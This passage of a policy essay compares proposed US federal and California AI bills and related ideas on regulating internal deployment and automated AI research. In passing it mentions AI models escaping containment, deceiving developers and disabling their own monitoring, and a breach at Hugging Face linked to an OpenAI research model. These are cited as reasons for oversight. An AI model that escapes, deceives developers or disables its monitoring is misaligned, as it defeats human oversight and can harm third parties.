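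In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff called for a law requiring AI companies to accept truly independent monitors inside the company. These monitors could see internal use, including before release, but they would need the authority to report or stop what they saw. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as relying on independent verification organisations to test models. These organisations would probably need years to develop the necessary expertise.

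The FRONTIER Act has changed a good deal since July, when Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it with support from both parties. According to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, the original bill covered both development and deployment and would have let the government suspend either. But it would have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, as Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation, explains.

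An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, also conflicted with state law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed the part that overrode state laws. A weak federal law can widen the gaps if it replaces a state law that already covers internal use.

The earlier draft also shows how fixing one gap can open another. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison from the Future of Privacy Forum, points out that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident didn't require anyone to have been hurt, so a harmless escape could have counted. But the definition left out models that deceive their developers, the only category in SB 53 that clearly covers near misses. The draft also covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, so a laboratory that sold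 nothing would have had no duties.

Trahan's revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues consider it the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards. If an evaluator found that a research model often disabled its monitoring, the model would not have exceeded any federal limit, and the government would have to decide that it was dangerous enough to block. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

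### The SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three bills that passes all four tests, and the only one with a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards. Companies would face civil penalties for violations, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. Jacobs, Maloy and Don Beyer are still asking experts for comments on the text.

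The bill also lets the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests models, set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what companies put into developing them. It could also require a certain amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

The bill gives CAISI this power but doesn't require CAISI to use it. If a company's research tripled in speed and CAISI did nothing, the company would have no new duties. Limits on inputs would be easier to enforce than limits on capabilities, because an inspector can count the chips running research agents but may disagree with the company about how fast its models are improving.

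Testing before internal deployment also wouldn't cover a model that escaped during the testing. The bill would partly address this by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face could have relied on such a rule without having to show that OpenAI had "deployed" the research model.

The most obvious cost is staff. METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people about eleven weeks, or roughly 28 person-weeks. If each test took as much work, and five companies each produced four new models a year, the government would need about twelve full-time evaluators. If each company instead changed its internal models enough to require five new tests a month, the government would need about 170. Testing internal models would be affordable only if CAISI chose carefully which changes to test.

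An approval requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to do the assessments. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues this about an earlier federal blueprint. The paper suggests that, with only about five frontier laboratories, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private assessment industry from nothing. This favours the SAFE AI Act over the other two bills, as long as Congress pays for the staff.

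Hashim and colleagues object most to the 18-month delay before most of the bill would take effect. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but if the president signed the bill in March 2027, most of it would not apply until September 2028. At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, a company could by then have made as much progress as would have taken about three years at the old rate. A shorter delay would give CAISI less time to hire people and write standards, so Congress might do better to start by requiring a few simple things of companies, such as telling CAISI which models they use for research.

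Other members of Congress have proposed stronger or weaker measures. Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties. A ban would address faster research, but it would need a definition that separated self-improvement from ordinary programming with AI tools. Stan (2026) also reports, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that Senate negotiators have worked on a draft that would impose a duty of care on companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. In *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) judged in October that the draft was a long way from a deal.

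### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's draft, which *Politico* published on 16 October, is harder to judge because it addresses some internal dangers well but is weak on enforcement. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, credits it with good provisions on security and with ways of handling failed containment and automated AI research. It improves on the original FRONTIER Act in these respects.

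But the Commerce Department couldn't block a dangerous model by itself. It would have to make a detailed case to a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Calvin points out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

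Outside evaluators could also certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Because the draft would override SB 53 and similar laws, California officials might stop receiving summaries of internal risks.

A reasonable argument for involving a court is that a government that can stop a model without giving public reasons can also use that power to punish a company it dislikes, and Anthropic has had a difficult relationship with the Trump administration. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the company worries more about enforcement against itself than about whether the government can enforce rules against everyone. A better compromise would let officials issue a short emergency order and have a judge review it within days. After the criticism,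 Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

### Rules the White House hasn't published

The Trump administration already decides in practice whether some models can reach customers. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's licensing as a formal version of this approach. Like the act, the administration's framework mainly controls release, so it doesn't stop a model awaiting approval from doing research inside the company.

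The main drawback of an unpublished framework is uncertainty. A company can't design a model to meet standards it can't read, and the public can't tell whether officials treated two companies alike. Such a framework is also easy for the next administration to abandon.

In October the administration also set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If the auditors can examine internal models, this could improve verification sooner than any of the bills. The effect would depend on who chooses the auditors, what they may see and whether officials read their reports. Congress hasn't passed a law requiring these audits, so it is unclear what penalty, if any, a company would face for refusing.

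### Regulating the company

Most frontier AI laws start with how much computing power went into a model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan suggest starting with the company instead. A law could apply to any company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research and development, whatever the size of its latest model. Bank examiners similarly look at how a bank manages its risks as a whole rather than approving each loan.

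Suppose the limit were $1 billion a year. The law would then cover the hypothetical San Francisco laboratory with $3 billion and no customers, which escapes all the state laws, if it spent half its money in a year. Spending on chips to run its research agents would count toward the limit, even though running them adds nothing to a model's training total. The company's duties could apply to its research as a whole, including its security, its supervision of agents and its plans for further automation, and nobody would have to establish the day internal deployment began.

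Spending is still an imperfect measure of danger. If better algorithms let the laboratory do the same research for $900 million, it would fall below the limit. A carmaker might exceed the limit by developing self-driving software that could never help build another AI system. Legislators could reduce this problem by limiting the law to companies that also train general-purpose models, but its coverage would then partly depend on the model again.

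The idea also doesn't specify what the duties are, only who has them. If the only duty were to publish a framework, a company could triple its research speed without having to do anything new to comply. If the law also required companies to report their research speed and let officials inspect their agents, it could address all four complaints. SB 53's revenue test already partly implements the idea, but revenue is a poor guide to how much research a company does.

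### Waiting before the next model

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They presumably wanted these tools because a country that slowed down would want to know whether its rivals had done the same. The letter didn't propose a particular limit.

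One signatory, who works at Google DeepMind, told Business Insider that government action was still needed after OpenAI's brief voluntary pause in August. The employee argued that only the leading companies are in a position to slow down, and that xAI would never do so voluntarily.

In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei made a more specific proposal. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. His wider plan includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause.

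The wait would apply before a company used the model internally for research, so the company couldn't avoid it by never releasing the model. The more the new model sped up research, the more the wait would delay the company. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the work the company did with its old model during a 90-day wait would have taken only 45 days with the new one, so the wait would set it back 45 days. If the new model made research ten times as fast, the delay would be 81 days. If it made research only 20 percent faster, the delay would be 15 days.

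The wait also limits how often models can improve their successors. Even if a company could build a new model overnight, a 90-day wait would allow only about four rounds a year, and a 60-day wait about six.

The phrase "much stronger" is difficult because a company could release a series of small improvements to its research staff, none of them much better than the last. As with material changes to an internal system, the law would have to require a comparison between each model and the last one that had completed a wait. It would also have to specify whether staff could use the new model for other work during the wait. A complete ban could hide problems, because the most worrying behaviour of Claude Mythos Preview appeared only after staff had begun using it. Testers would probably learn more from limited use under close monitoring.

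OpenAI's Chris Lehane thinks open-source models, many of them Chinese, are only months behind the best closed ones. A few 90-day waits could use up much of that lead if foreign developers didn't also wait. This is why the letter's call for an international effort makes sense, although the tools it asks for don't yet exist.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is more convincing against the assessments and resident evaluators, which have fixed costs that large companies can pay more easily, than against the wait. The wait would burden the leading companies most, because they are the first to have much stronger models, and a start-up that used somebody else's released model might never face one. Sacks could still argue that Anthropic would help write the definitions. This is a good reason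 for officials to have their own experts, but it doesn't show that the wait itself is a bad idea.

### California's proposed speed limit

A California bill comes closest to the trigger that existing laws lack. Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act on 7 December, with Attorney General Rob Bonta as a sponsor, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The bill would cap the share of a company's computing power that goes into recursive self-improvement, and make the company wait before using a new model internally to train other models. The state's Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every three months.

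Developers would also have to publish monthly reports on how they divided their computing power between safety and capabilities work, and independent evaluators would verify the reports. This requirement passes all four tests in theory. Becker wants the bill to cover the five laboratories moving fastest, but hasn't named them.

A cap on the *share* of computing power used for self-improvement would let a company use more as it grew. If the cap were 20 percent, a company with a million chips could use 200,000 of them for self-improvement, and if it bought another million, it could use 400,000. OES could lower the cap to 10 percent, but a company buying chips that quickly might always be ahead of the next review. A cap on the amount would avoid this, though it would place a heavier limit on a large company that also did more safety research.

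Companies would also argue about which chips to count. A coding agent might repair a customer's software and later improve training code. Researchers might learn from a safety experiment how to make models more capable. If "self-improvement" covered all use of AI to improve AI, it could include much of the work at the leading companies. But a company could avoid a cap on fully automated research by keeping one person to approve results.

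The plan to cover only the five fastest laboratories would spare small developers, but it would make a company's duties depend on how fast its rivals are. A laboratory whose research sped up sharply could still rank sixth and not be covered. OES would also have to measure research speed well enough to rank the companies, when even METR found it difficult to measure at a single company. A list based on spending would be easier to produce and harder to dispute.

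Becker said the cost of independent evaluation was still being worked out. OES would need experts who could set a sensible limit and defend it in court. To protect trade secrets, the state would do better to publish only rough figures from the monthly reports. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor would decide whether to sign the bill. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package, introduced the same day, that includes emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

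### Smaller repairs

Closing some gaps wouldn't require a new regulator. For example, California could define when a company uses a model "extensively" inside the organisation, since such use triggers the duty to review safeguards. A definition based on the number of users would miss six researchers who run thousands of agents. A better definition would cover any model that either uses more than a certain amount of computing power or can edit training code, launch training runs or change its own monitoring. The access criterion would catch a small team that gives a model dangerous access, and a company could check it from its permission settings.

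The definition would mean some extra reviews for companies. It could also delay safety researchers who give a small experimental model permission to edit code, so the state might exempt models that work on an isolated copy of the code. New York's new office could perhaps make this change itself.

Registration could also go further than it will in New York, where a large developer must identify itself but needn't list its internal models. A confidential register could record each model that does AI research, when staff began using it and what it can change. Developers could complete the register quickly, and an official could use it to notice that a quarterly summary had omitted a model. The duty to register would have to depend on computing power or research spending to cover a laboratory without revenue. The register should leave out a model's weaknesses and the company's methods for security.

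Governments could also share the reports they already receive. From January, New York will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. If New York passed on its reports, California could learn of an incident at a developer covered by both laws up to twelve days before its own deadline. Illinois could join the arrangement, and the three states could employ one team of specialists to read the reports instead of competing to hire separate teams.

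But New York and California define reportable incidents in almost the same way, so neither could tell the other about an escape that hurt nobody. OpenAI told the European Commission about the Hugging Face breach, so the Commission could have told California, whose emergency office had no right to a report. California could fill that gap by requiring developers to send it a copy of any incident report they file with another government.

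A copying rule would need no new definition of an incident and would cost companies almost nothing to follow, but it might make them more reluctant to report incidents to the Commission when they weren't sure the law required it. California could limit that effect by promising not to treat a copied report as an admission that the company had broken state law.
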